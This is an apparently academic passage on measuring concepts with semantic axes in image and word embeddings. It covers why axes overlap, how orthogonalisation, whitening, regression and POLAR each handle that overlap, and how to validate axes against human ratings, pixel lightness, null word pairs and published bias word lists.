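Comparing the cosine with the correlation helps show why two axes are linked. A high cosine comes from the words and the encoder, so it will affect other collections too. A low cosine with a high correlation suggests that the link comes from the corpus, and it may be a finding. For example, an art historian would want to know if the violent pictures in a collection also tend to show distorted bodies.

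Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, separate the two sources for directions built from labelled photographs instead of pole terms. A direction that comes from averaging pictures of airplanes also picks up sky, because the two appear together. They labelled photographs of everyday objects for 256 concepts and trained a small network on top of SigLIP 2 to produce new embeddings. To summarise the overlap among K directions, they use the root mean square of the cosines:

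overlap = √( sum of (dⱼ · dₖ)² over all j ≠ k / (K(K − 1)) )

With simple averages, the overlap was 0.171. Estimating all the directions in one regression, so that each concept's direction took account of the other labels, reduced it to 0.111. Co-occurrence in the photographs thus explains part of the overlap between directions. Some of the remaining overlap may still come from things that appear together, because the regression can only control for concepts on the list and a language model supplied the labels.

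### Words that occur on two of the artwork axes

Some of the overlap between Boisnard's axes is visible in the word lists:

| Word | Where it occurs | Effect on the two axes |
|---|---|---|
| domination | second pole of the colonial and power axes | pulls them together |
| oppression | second pole of the conflict and power axes | pulls them together |
| power | second pole of the conflict axis (as "implicit power") and of the power axis | pulls them together |
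| tradition | first pole of the institution and power axes | pulls them together |
| harmony | first pole of the body and power axes | pulls them together |
| protest | first pole of the conflict axis, second pole of the institution axis | pulls them in opposite directions |
| violence | first pole of the conflict axis (as "explicit violence"), second pole of the body axis | pulls them in opposite directions |

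Six of the ten possible pairs of axes share a word, including all four pairs that contain the power axis. A painting that matches "domination" will score higher on both the colonial and the power axis, so the two results partly rest on the same evidence.

By a rough calculation, one repeated word makes two axes only modestly similar. Suppose each pole is an average of n terms, and all the terms share one component but are otherwise unrelated. Subtracting one pole from the other removes that component. Two axes with one repeated word on the same side then have a cosine of 1/(2n), or 0.10 for lists of five. This is similar to the average of 0.09 to 0.15 that Bux and colleagues measured among adjective axes with no such repetition.

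Related words could easily matter more than repeated ones. "Exploitation" appears only on the colonial axis, but it's close in meaning to "oppression" and "control". Three of the axes also run from mostly pleasant words to mostly unpleasant ones. If two axes each have a cosine of 0.5 with a direction from good to bad and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The published percentages don't show that the axes are independent, because they depend on where zero falls on each axis. In OpenAI CLIP, 87.8% of the works fall on the trauma side of the body axis, and at least about 70% fall on the order side of the power axis, which is also the side of "harmony". More than half of the works must therefore be on the side of "trauma" on one axis and "harmony" on the other, but the two axes could still rank the works in nearly the same order.

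Boisnard didn't report the cosines or correlations, but has published the study's raw data. Anyone with the scores for each axis can compute the correlations in minutes. Computing the cosines requires only the word lists, the encoders and a decision about whether to average the words or encode them together.

The correlations would show how much each of the five results adds to the others. If five standardised scores all correlate at 0.5, their average varies as much as the average of about 1.7 uncorrelated scores.

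### Overlap that reflects meaning

Some overlap between axes is accurate, because people's ratings on different scales overlap too. That overlap in ratings let Osgood reduce many scales to three factors. An encoder that placed "kind" at a right angle to "soft" would miss part of how people use the words.

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this with two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They left out four scales that were too similar to others and built an axis for each of the remaining 32 from ten antonym pairs. They compared the cosine between every two axes with the correlation between the same two scales in the American survey. Scales that correlated strongly in people's ratings had high cosines between their axes.

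They also looked for a few directions that would account for most of the variance among the axes. If all 32 axes were at right angles, each direction would account for 3.1 percent of the variance, and any three for about 9 percent. The top three accounted for over 45 percent in the smaller model and over 33 percent in the larger one. Together these three directions spanned a space much like the one from the survey, although evaluation was the only survey dimension that matched well on its own.

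The overlap affects what the models write. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked each model which of two opposite adjectives it associated more with a word such as "piano". They then *steered* the model by adding an axis to its internal vector for the word, and asked again. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. This spillover grew with the cosine between the two axes. The spillover was much weaker in the larger model, but steering also had much less effect on the intended axis, so the larger model's concepts are not necessarily more independent.

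Kozlowski and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the vectors that models assign to single words, reported in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, and many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between scales in the survey, which is good evidence that much of the overlap reflects how people associate ideas.

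The artwork axes may overlap for a different reason. Those studies used antonyms, language models and everyday words, whereas Boisnard put "domination" on two of the artwork axes. Overlap that comes from human associations can also include stereotypes. Whether to remove it depends on the research question. A study of how captions associate power with colonialism needs the overlap, but a study that treats power and colonialism as separate findings has to account for it.

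### Reporting the overlap

The simplest remedy is to publish two tables for each encoder, one with the cosine between each pair of axes and one with the correlation between their scores. These show how separate the results are without distorting them. Five axes make only ten pairs, so a study can print them all. A summary such as the root mean square can hide a problem. If one pair has a cosine of 0.6 and the other nine have cosines of 0, the root mean square is only 0.19.

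The tables should come before any correction because every correction changes what the axes measure. If two axes correlate at 0.9 in all three encoders, the researcher can treat them as one result.

### Removing shared words

A researcher can measure how much of the overlap comes from a repeated word by deleting it from one or both lists, rebuilding the axes, and comparing the cosines before and after. If removing "domination" lowered the cosine between the colonial and power axes only from 0.45 to 0.40, the repeated word would explain little of the overlap.

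Deleting a word from an axis also changes the concept the axis measures. A power axis without "domination", "oppression", "tradition" and "harmony" sets order, stability, balance and continuity against power, control, authority and hierarchy, which is a milder contrast.

Two different words can also measure the same thing. Zhou and Gerych merge labels that match the same images to a similar degree. A researcher could find pole terms to merge in the same way, by correlating their cosines across the corpus. If the cosines for "oppression" and "exploitation" rise and fall together over 300 paintings, putting the two words on separate axes doesn't stop those axes from overlapping.

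### What each correction does to one painting

The remaining remedies alter the axes, the embeddings or the scores. Suppose the power and colonial axes have a cosine of 0.5, and a painting is 0.10 above the corpus average on the first and 0.05 above it on the second. The corrections give different results:

| Correction | Power | Colonial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Orthogonalise in sequence, power first | 0.100 | 0.000 |
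| Orthogonalise in sequence, colonial first | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Orthogonalise symmetrically | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| Regress colonial on power (correlation 0.8, equal spread) | 0.100 | −0.030 |
| Solve for both axes at once | 0.100 | 0.000 |

The painting can score as colonial, neutral or less colonial than expected, depending on the correction, so researchers who correct their scores have to explain their choice.

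### Making the axes orthogonal

Orthogonalising axes means turning them until they are at right angles. The sequential method, Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first axis and removes its direction from the second, using the same subtraction that removed valence from the colonial axis. The researcher then normalises the result. A third axis loses whatever it shares with the first two, and so on. This method shows what a second axis adds to the first, and it makes sense when there is a reason to put one axis first, as there was with valence.

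Without such a reason, the order is arbitrary. In the example, the painting's colonial score drops to zero if the power axis comes first and doesn't change if the colonial axis comes first. Five axes can be ordered in 120 ways. The later an axis comes, the less it may resemble the words that define it.

Symmetric orthogonalisation turns all the axes together and finds the set at right angles that is closest to the originals. If the rows of a matrix D are the axes, then D Dᵀ is the table of their cosines, and the new axes are

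D′ = (D Dᵀ)^(−1/2) D

Two axes that start 60 degrees apart each turn by 15 degrees to become perpendicular, so each has a cosine of 0.97 with its original direction. This method treats the axes equally, but it moves all of them away from the directions defined by their pole terms.

Zhou and Gerych tested the symmetric method by adding up an image's scores on ten of its attributes and using the total to search for that image among 278. With their estimated directions, 57.5 percent of searches put the right image in the top five. Replacing the directions with the closest orthogonal set raised this to 65.7 percent, since the total no longer counted shared parts twice. Training the small network to separate the concepts did better, at 72.8 percent, which suggests that new axes can't fully undo overlap in the embeddings themselves.

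However, the separated directions were worse at identifying their own concepts. Zhou and Gerych measured how often a picture with the concept outranks one without it. The simple averages, which overlap most, scored 0.907 and the separated directions 0.868. Sky is useful evidence that a picture contains an airplane, and separating the airplane direction from the sky direction removes some of that evidence. So orthogonal axes suit a study that adds scores together better than one that ranks paintings on a single concept.

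Orthogonal axes can still have correlated scores, as the example of dark interiors showed. Making the axes orthogonal is therefore the wrong way to get uncorrelated scores.

### Whitening

*Whitening* is a transformation that makes a set of embeddings vary equally in every direction. It subtracts the mean embedding m and multiplies by a matrix W:

y = W(x − m), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Whitening shrinks directions in which the images vary a lot and stretches directions in which they barely vary. If the researcher also transforms the axes with W, the correlation of the scores equals the cosine between the new axes, so the two measures of overlap agree. That cosine need not be zero, so two axes with similar words can still overlap after whitening.

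Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, point out that infinitely many matrices W satisfy the condition, since rotating whitened data leaves it white. Every such W gives the same dot products between whole embeddings, so the choice doesn't matter there, but it does when a researcher whitens a table of scores with a named column for each axis. For that purpose they recommend ZCA-cor, which keeps the new columns as similar as possible to the old ones. It makes all five scores uncorrelated without ranking the axes, but each new column mixes in some of the other original scores.

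*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* recommends whitening embeddings because it removes the freedom to rotate the space, leaving coordinates that are fixed except for their order and signs. This helps researchers look for a model's own dimensions, but a study that chooses its poles already has its directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) whitens embeddings before testing them for associations between groups of words. In GPT-2, an early language model, 2,000 random vectors had an average cosine of 0.997 with one another, so they pointed in almost the same direction. Whitening brought the average close to zero in all seven models tested. Subtracting one pole from another already cancels much of the component that the vectors share, so whitening helps a two-pole axis less.

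Kozlowski and colleagues applied whitening to their language-model embeddings, using a method that other researchers had designed to keep steering along one axis from affecting others. The average correlation between words' positions and people's ratings fell by about 20 percent. They argue that people draw on the shared variance when they judge words, so removing it removes part of the meaning. The result is a strong argument against whitening by default when the aim is to match human associations.

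Whitening also amplifies directions that may be little more than noise. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) studied 5,000 photographs in six encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. Each encoder's leading directions accounted for 66 to 69 percent of the embeddings' squared length before whitening and 9 to 27 percent afterwards. The rest then lay in directions along which the images had hardly differed before whitening.

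The artwork corpus is too small for whitening in any case. The large version of OpenAI's CLIP produces embeddings with 768 dimensions, but 303 images can vary along at most 302 independent directions, so their covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. A researcher would have to estimate Σ from a larger collection or add a constant to its diagonal, and either choice would affect the scores.

### Regressing one score on another

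Regression needs only the scores. The researcher predicts each work's colonial score from its power score and keeps the difference, called the residual:

residual = colonial score − (intercept + slope × power score)

A positive residual means a painting is more colonial than other works with the same power score. The residuals have no linear correlation with the power scores in that corpus. In the example, the correlation is 0.8 and both sets of scores have the same spread, so the slope is 0.8. The painting's predicted score is 0.08 and its actual score is 0.05, so its residual is -0.03.

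Sequential orthogonalisation subtracts an amount that depends on the cosine between the axes, whereas regression uses a slope that depends on the corpus. Regression therefore also removes correlations that come from the artworks. If colonial scenes in a collection do tend to show domination, regression removes that pattern along with any overlap in the words. The residual also changes when the collection changes.

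Residuals become less trustworthy as the correlation between axes rises. At a correlation of 0.8, their standard deviation is 60 percent of the original, and at 0.95 it is 31 percent. The incidental effects of wording don't shrink in proportion, so they can make up much of the residual.

### Solving for all the axes at once

POLAR, the framework that Mathew and colleagues developed for word embeddings, leaves the axes where they are and changes how it reads positions on them. An ordinary score projects an embedding onto each axis separately. POLAR looks for the amounts of all the axes that together rebuild the embedding:

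x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The amounts c are the new coordinates. For axes at right angles and of length 1, they equal the ordinary scores. For two overlapping axes with scores p₁ and p₂ and a cosine of r, they are

c₁ = (p₁ − r p₂) / (1 − r²) and c₂ = (p₂ − r p₁) / (1 − r²)

In the example, c₁ is 0.10 and c₂ is zero, because a move of 0.10 along the power axis accounts for both of the painting's scores. The coordinates show which combination of the chosen axes best describes an item, not how similar the item is to each pole. Adding a sixth axis can change the coordinates on the other five.

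Nearly parallel axes make the coordinates unstable. If the cosine between two axes is 0.95, scores of 0.10 and 0.10 give coordinates of 0.051 and 0.051. If the second score drops to 0.09, the coordinates become 0.149 and −0.051. A change of 0.01, which a slight rewording could cause, moves both coordinates by about 0.10 and reverses the sign of one.

Mathew and colleagues had a related problem when they used many axes. They calculated the coordinates with a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. Their word embeddings had 300 dimensions, and they left results for close to 300 axes out of their graphs because the coordinates there were so unreliable. The method worked again with all 1,468 antonym pairs, although many sets of coordinates could then reproduce the same word's embedding. The pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest values overall.

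These coordinates still made sense to people. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw POLAR's five strongest axes mixed with five weak ones and chose those that suited the word best. Their top choice was one of the strongest axes 87.6 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Agreement with POLAR fell quickly after the first two choices, and the annotators also disagreed with one another about the later ones.

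Another option is to choose axes that overlap less. Mathew and colleagues start with the axis along which words vary most, then repeatedly add the one with the lowest average dot product with those already chosen. Their formula keeps the signs of the dot products, so it would favor an axis that points almost exactly opposite to an earlier one, even though the two overlap almost completely. Taking absolute values fixes this. The procedure suits a researcher with a long list of antonyms and no strong preference among them. A historian who wants to compare colonialism with power can't replace one of them with "sweet" and "sour" just to reduce the overlap.

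## Checking an axis against people, physical facts and other models

An axis can be at right angles to every other axis in a study and still not measure the quality it is named after. For example, a score meant to show how political a painting is might mostly reflect how gloomy it looks. The encoder would return the same score each time, so the measurement would be repeatable, but it would have low *validity*, which is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

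Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, describe how to build trust in a measure when there is no ground truth. One of their tests is convergent validity, which requires the measure to correlate with other credible measures of the same thing. For an axis, the other measure could be people's ratings, a physical quantity or the scores from another encoder. Another encoder's scores are the weakest check of the three, because that encoder may need checking just as much.

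### Ratings of things and people

The broadest comparisons with human ratings come from earlier work on word embeddings, which did not involve images. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or sports by danger. About 25 people rated the items in each combination. The size axis was the average of the nine lines from each of "small", "little" and "tiny" to each of "large", "big" and "huge".

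The median correlation between the axes and the ratings was 0.47. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities, although the embedding and the method were the same. Disagreement between raters explains little of the mismatch between axes and ratings. When Grand and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings typically correlated at 0.94, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the median only to 0.52.

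Extreme items made some of the axes look better. In the 32 combinations with statistically significant results, removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. People also agreed slightly less about the remaining items. An axis that separates war posters from bowls of fruit may therefore be much worse at ordering the paintings in between.

Joseph and Morgan's *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) compared embeddings with beliefs about 57 kinds of people, including judges, nurses and thugs. Their survey covered 17 dimensions, and they added three earlier sets of ratings. Across all the embeddings, word lists and formulas they tried, the average correlation was 0.32. The correlation depended more on the dimension than on the method. For instance, embeddings matched the survey far better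 on gender than on race.

As in *The Geometry of Culture*, how well the embeddings did seems to depend mainly on how much people's ratings varied between items. Across the 17 dimensions, this variance correlated at 0.91 with the embeddings' performance. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of heavily racialised but ungendered identities might reverse the result. So whether an axis is valid depends on the items it is used to measure. A gender axis that works for occupations could fail for items that barely differ in gender.

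### Ratings of pictures

Image-text encoders have had mixed results too. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs with everyday opposites: happy and sad, scary and peaceful, new and old, natural and synthetic, complex and simple. For each pair of opposites, they made 15 sets of two photographs and asked 25 people which photograph in a set fitted the description better. CLIP's scores matched people's choices about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

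The vocabulary of art history did much worse. *WP-CLIP* (Ghildyal, Wang and Liu, 2025) tested the five oppositions that the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin used to describe style. One is linear against painterly, meaning clear outlines against softer boundaries made with colour and texture. Annotators learned each opposition before they rated the pictures. CLIP's scores had almost no correlation with their ratings (−0.06 to 0.06). Fine-tuning CLIP on 1,000 annotated paintings raised the correlations to between 0.30 and 0.57 on a test set of 800 AI-generated pictures.

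Wang and colleagues warned that CLIP struggles with uncommon professional terms, such as "rule of thirds". Boisnard's "otherness" and "exoticism" are closer to Wölfflin's specialist terms than to everyday words like "happy" and "sad", so a comparison with human ratings would be especially useful for the colonial axis.

An axis can fail even when the embeddings contain the information people respond to, because the difference between the two words may not point towards it. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a predictor that was trained on people's ratings and used unmodified CLIP embeddings reached an average rank correlation of 0.706 with aesthetic ratings of art, fashion and landscapes. *Projecting Beauty* (2026) cites similar results for encoders trained without captions.

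A correlation with human ratings should also be compared with how well people's ratings correlate with one another. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* used ratings of how well AI-generated paintings matched their prompts. CLIP's similarity scores correlated with the average rating at about 0.4, while different people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.7. CLIP's result would have looked respectable if people had also agreed with one another at only 0.4. The study didn't test an axis, but the same comparison applies to one.

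### Checking brightness against pixels

A researcher can check a brightness axis without raters by calculating each image's lightness from its file and comparing the result with the axis score. Boisnard mentions CIELAB, a colour system that separates lightness from colour, as the objective way to measure luminance.

Each pixel has a relative luminance Y, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Except in the very darkest pixels, its CIELAB lightness is

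L* = 116 × Y^(1/3) − 16

The cube root roughly matches how people perceive lightness. A grey with 18 percent of the luminance of white has a lightness (L*) of about 50, halfway up the scale. Averaging L* over the pixels gives one number per artwork, and the rank correlation between these numbers and the axis scores measures how well the axis orders the corpus by lightness.

The researcher has to decide in advance what "bright" means, because trying several measures and keeping the one that fits best would make the check worthless. One measure is the average lightness of the pixels, and another is the share of pixels above some threshold. If a neon sign fills 5 percent of a photograph at a lightness of 95 and the rest is at 5, the average is only 9.5, yet a viewer might well call the sign bright. The pixels should also come from the image after the encoder's own cropping, since a white border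 that the encoder never receives could otherwise affect the result.

A second check is to vary the brightness of a single picture and compare the scores. Wang and colleagues did this with 200 photographs, using "Bright photo." and "Dark photo." as the poles, and found that the scores closely followed the changes. Because the subject stays the same in every copy, this shows that the axis responds to light, but not that light explains the differences between one picture and another. Suppose that darkening a painting lowers its score by 0.02, but replacing its subject with a neon sign raises the score by 0.10. Scores could then follow brightness across altered copies and still depend mostly on subject across a corpus. That would fit the high brightness scores of Kosuth's dark neon photographs, so a study needs both checks.

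Words within an image can also complicate the measurement. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) tested a version of CLIP on pictures of colour names printed in the wrong colour, such as "red" in green letters. On a white background, CLIP chose the written colour 81 percent of the time and the colour of the letters only 17 percent. Kosuth's neon pieces consist of words, so CLIP may be reading the words as well as matching the pieces to captions about neon. Blurring the letters while keeping the average lightness the same would help test this.

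Arias and colleagues also found that CLIP rarely labelled pictures of plain shapes as white, grey or black when another colour was present. When a coloured shape was on a white, grey or black background, CLIP labelled the picture with the shape's colour 91 percent of the time. A brightness axis might therefore work less well for a charcoal drawing with one red mark than for a landscape.

Passing a brightness check is only weak evidence that an encoder can measure other properties. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that CLIP was best at locating objects by colour, less good with shape and material, and worst with size and position. A physical check is most useful as a *positive control*, a test that the method ought to pass. If an encoder can't order paintings by lightness, there is more reason to doubt its ranking of them by politics.

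### Six encoders and 4,950 grey objects

Bux and colleagues compared six encoders (CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2, ALIGN, FLAVA and Qwen3-VL-Embedding) to find out which adjectives could safely become controls in design software, such as a slider that makes a chair "more elegant". They rendered 4,950 3D objects from ten categories in the same matte grey, so that only shape could affect the scores.

The word pairs came in three tiers. Geometric pairs, such as tall and short, were the positive controls. Affective pairs, such as elegant and messy, described the impression a shape makes. Irrelevant pairs, such as loud and quiet, had no plausible connection to a still grey object, which makes them *null axes*. For every axis and category, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of encoders and averaged the 15 correlations.

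| Tier | Word pairs | Mean rank correlation | After correcting for noise between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 7 | 0.441 | 0.548 |
| Affective | 32 | 0.364 | 0.464 |
| Irrelevant | 20 | 0.135 | 0.184 |

A randomly chosen affective axis had higher agreement than a randomly chosen irrelevant one about 91 percent of the time. Geometric axes had higher agreement than affective ones in about 66 percent of such comparisons.

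The last column corrects for the noise that comes from averaging only eight views of each object. The researchers scored every object twice, using four views each time, and estimated each encoder's reliability, r, from how closely the two rankings matched. Dividing the correlation between encoders e and f by √(rₑ × r_f) estimates how well they would agree without that noise. All three tiers rose, and their order stayed the same.

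### Why irrelevant words set the baseline

Bux and colleagues also tried random directions, and the encoders' rankings along these correlated at −0.003. Zero is still a poor baseline for word axes, because CLIP and SigLIP 2 are given the same words, "loud" and "quiet", whereas their random directions are unrelated. If captions often use "loud" for busy patterns and "quiet" for plain rooms, several encoders could rank ornate chairs as louder than simple ones for reasons unrelated to sound.

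If we compared the agreement between two encoders with zero, almost any pair of ordinary words would look meaningful. With 500 objects, a correlation of 0.135 would easily pass a standard significance test. The irrelevant pairs are a better baseline because they show how much agreement comes from using the same words. An axis's own meaning is a good explanation only if its agreement exceeds that baseline.

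Irrelevant word pairs are hard to find. The 20 pairs include "crowded" and "empty", which could describe a bookshelf, and "active" and "passive", which define one of Osgood's three factors. Any relevance these pairs do have raises the baseline and makes the test stricter. For paintings, the list would need safer pairs such as "punctual" and "tardy", because "wet" and "dry" or "hot" and "cold" could separate seascapes from deserts.

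The baseline also shows which form of pole term works best:

| Form | Geometric | Affective | Irrelevant | Affective minus irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| One adjective | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Two phrases, such as "an elegant chair" | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

(The last column comes from unrounded values.) Phrases raised agreement compared with bare adjectives, but by about as much on irrelevant axes as on relevant ones, so the gap stayed at 0.23. Without the irrelevant tier, the phrases would look like a clear improvement. Leaving out the second pole cut the gap to 0.06. Grand and colleagues found a similar weakness in word embeddings, where axes with only one pole had a median correlation of 0.06 with people's ratings.

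### Where the encoders agreed

Agreement depended heavily on the kind of object. Three affective pairs applied to all ten categories: modern and traditional, elegant and messy, and luxurious and cheap. Their average agreement ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. With each category's full list of affective pairs, some categories even reversed the usual order of the tiers:

| Category | Geometric | Affective |
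|---|---|---|
| Jars | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Cars | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Cabinets | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Clocks | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Bookshelves | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Agreement also depended on the words. It averaged 0.53 for "minimalist" and "ornate", but was 0.24 for "masculine" and "feminine" and only 0.14 for "natural" and "artificial", which is no better than for the irrelevant pairs. For "luxurious" and "cheap", it was 0.47 on jars and 0.10 on bookshelves, so Bux and colleagues would offer a slider between those words to someone designing a jar but not a bookshelf.

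To explain the differences, they measured whether each axis points in a direction along which the objects actually vary:

A = Σ λₖ (d · uₖ)²

Here d is the axis, the 20 vectors uₖ are the directions in which a category's embeddings vary most, and λₖ is the share of the variation along each. The rank correlation between this alignment and agreement was 0.78 for geometric axes, 0.72 for affective axes and 0.24 for irrelevant ones. Clocks vary in shape, but apparently not much along the affective axes. Joseph and Morgan's survey is consistent with this, since embeddings did worst on the dimensions where identities differed least. Low agreement may therefore mean that a corpus varies little along the axis, even if the words are well chosen.

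Bux and colleagues also checked whether the affective axes simply duplicated the geometric ones. The average absolute cosine between affective and geometric axes was between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the encoder. The closest pair was "minimalist–ornate" and "simple–complex", at 0.24 on average and 0.42 at most. They conclude that the geometric pairs can't explain the agreement on affective ones. The low cosines support this, but correlating the affective and geometric scores would be a stronger test.

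### When models agree with each other and not with people

Bux and colleagues had no human ratings, and they state that agreement between encoders doesn't show that the encoders agree with people. The encoders may share training data, linguistic conventions and biases. If web pages often call curved furniture feminine, six encoders can learn the same association, whether or not people looking at a grey chair would make it.

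Some evidence suggests that the models don't agree merely because they are built alike. CLIP and OpenCLIP have similar designs and training objectives, but they agreed at only 0.34 on affective axes, slightly below the average. SigLIP 2 agreed most with ALIGN and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, both at 0.47, although they differ in architecture and training. However, models with different architectures can still learn the same mistake from similar captions.

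*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compared how people and AI models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, rated 347 images for beauty and emotion. In all six AI conditions, images with higher beauty scores also had much higher scores for awe and entrancement. People's ratings showed no significant correlation between beauty and either emotion. The models gave ratings in response to instructions and didn't use semantic axes, but checking them only against one another would have made the link between beauty and these emotions look convincing.

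Disagreement between encoders can therefore be more conclusive than agreement. If two encoders rank the same paintings by lightness in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong, but both could be wrong even if their orders match. Checking for agreement is an easy way to discard weak axes before collecting human ratings for the rest. The geometric tier could also be checked directly against the object proportions recorded in the 3D files, to see whether the objects that score as tall really are.

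### Disagreement about political art

A political axis can't be checked against a physical measurement, as a light-dark axis can be checked against lightness values. When SigLIP ranks African masks among the most political works and OpenAI CLIP doesn't, neither is necessarily wrong. "Political" might be closer to colonial history in one encoder and to the avant-garde in the other, which is roughly Boisnard's view. The axis's two phrases might also be so weakly related to these pictures that incidental details determine the order.

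Null axes can help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could calculate how well the three encoders' rankings agree on the political axis, on the brightness axis and on 20 irrelevant axes, such as "punctual" to "tardy". If agreement on politics is no higher than on the irrelevant axes, there is little reason to think the encoders share any idea of political art. A researcher who cited museums or postcolonial theory would then be explaining a difference that almost any words could produce. If agreement is well above that baseline except on the masks, the masks are a specific exception that needs explaining.

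The masks also need a separate check because they are photographs of objects in a corpus of mostly paintings, so their embeddings may lie far from the corpus average. Such items tend to get extreme scores on many axes, whatever the words. If SigLIP also puts the masks near one end of most null axes, their political scores reflect how unusual they are in this corpus more than they reflect politics. Boisnard includes no null axes, so the published results can't rule this out.

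Human ratings are useful even without a single correct answer, as long as the question is narrow enough. There may be no correct answer to how political a Vermeer is, but researchers can measure how political art historians think it is. They should first check how well the historians agree with one another. If the historians agree with each other but not with museum visitors, averaging the two groups would hide the disagreement, so researchers should compare an encoder's scores with each group separately.

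An axis can also be tested against historical records. Bommasani and Liang use the term predictive validity for a measure's ability to predict credible measures of related things. For a political axis, one related fact is whether a government attacked a work for political reasons. The Nazi regime's 1937 exhibition of "degenerate art" included works by Kirchner, Dix and Meidner, all of whom are in Boisnard's corpus. If the axis ranked the exhibited works above similar works from the same years, it would have some support from outside the encoder. That support would apply to a particular sense of "political", because the regime also condemned abstract paintings with no political subject.

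## What earlier tests of word choice found

Researchers can test an axis against surveys and historical records, which come from outside the encoder. An easier test is to replace the pole terms with others that should mean the same and see which results change. Researchers have run such tests mostly on word embeddings in studies of social bias, where a typical axis runs from male words to female ones.

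### Where published word lists came from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of "seeds", their name for pole terms and similar words, from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from the texts they were studying, six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences, and five used words the researchers chose by hand. Some papers used more than one of these methods. The words in a reused list may be rarer in a new corpus or mean something else there, but reuse is tempting because a published list looks tested. Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list for one paper.

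Some word lists already contained the result they were supposed to test. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a study using it to measure the link between women and domestic work would partly measure the link between women and words for women. A list for unpleasantness included "cancer", which some texts may mention more often alongside one group than another, whatever the writers think of either group.

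### Six lists of female words

To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec on four small collections: New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles, Goodreads reviews of romance books, and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books. They trained 20 models on each collection, each on a new random sample of its documents, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the sample.

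In one test, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took six published lists of female words and calculated each list's cosine similarity to an average of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but very different ones in the history and biography reviews. The gap between the two genres was large with some lists and very small with others. The scholar's conclusion would therefore depend on which list they used.

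However, the six lists differ in meaning as well as wording. The list from *The Geometry of Culture* begins with "woman", "women" and "she". Another contains "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third consists of stereotypically female roles such as "nanny", "hairdresser" and "socialite". An embedding that places "she" and "socialite" at different distances from unpleasantness may be accurate. The experiment is strong evidence against borrowing a list because of its label, but it doesn't measure how much results would differ between true synonyms.

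### Shuffled pairs

Antoniak and Mimno also tested whether it matters which word is paired with which. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between paired words. With matched gender pairs, such as "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she", the first component accounted for far more of the variation than any other. When they shuffled the partners, no component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all appeared at the same end of the first component.

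For social class, by contrast, shuffled pairs gave a main component that explained more variation than the one from deliberate pairs such as "richest" and "poorest". Shuffling made no significant difference for lists of names.

An axis built from plain averages stays the same however the words are paired. Pairing matters only if the researcher uses principal components or normalises each difference before averaging.

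### Lists that are too similar

An axis works badly if its two lists are nearly alike. Antoniak and Mimno measured this with *coherence*: they ranked the whole vocabulary along an axis and took the gap between the average ranks of the two lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of their results for published lists in the Wikipedia collection:

| First list | Second list | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
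| Career words | Family words | 0.93 |
| "sister", "mother", "aunt" and others | "brother", "father", "uncle" and others | 0.91 |
| "countrywoman", "sororal", "witches" and others | "countryman", "fraternal", "wizards" and others | 0.38 |
| Asian surnames | Chinese surnames | 0.11 |
| Black American surnames | White American surnames | 0.05 |

The last two lists both contain "Harris" and "Robinson", so no method could separate them well. The two lists of gendered words in the third row contain unusual words and score far below the lists of relatives, though they should be easy to tell apart.

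They also made artificial word lists, each from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. The more similar two lists were, the less variation the main component explained. The correlation was −0.67 in the Wikipedia collection, and they reported similar trends in the other collections.

### What the reproduction confirmed

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments from the published description because the original code was not available. They confirmed that lists with the same label give very different measurements, and that shuffling gender pairs blurs the gender direction. Like Antoniak and Mimno, they also found exceptions in which shuffled pairs explained more variation than ordered ones. Similar lists had lower coherence in all four collections.

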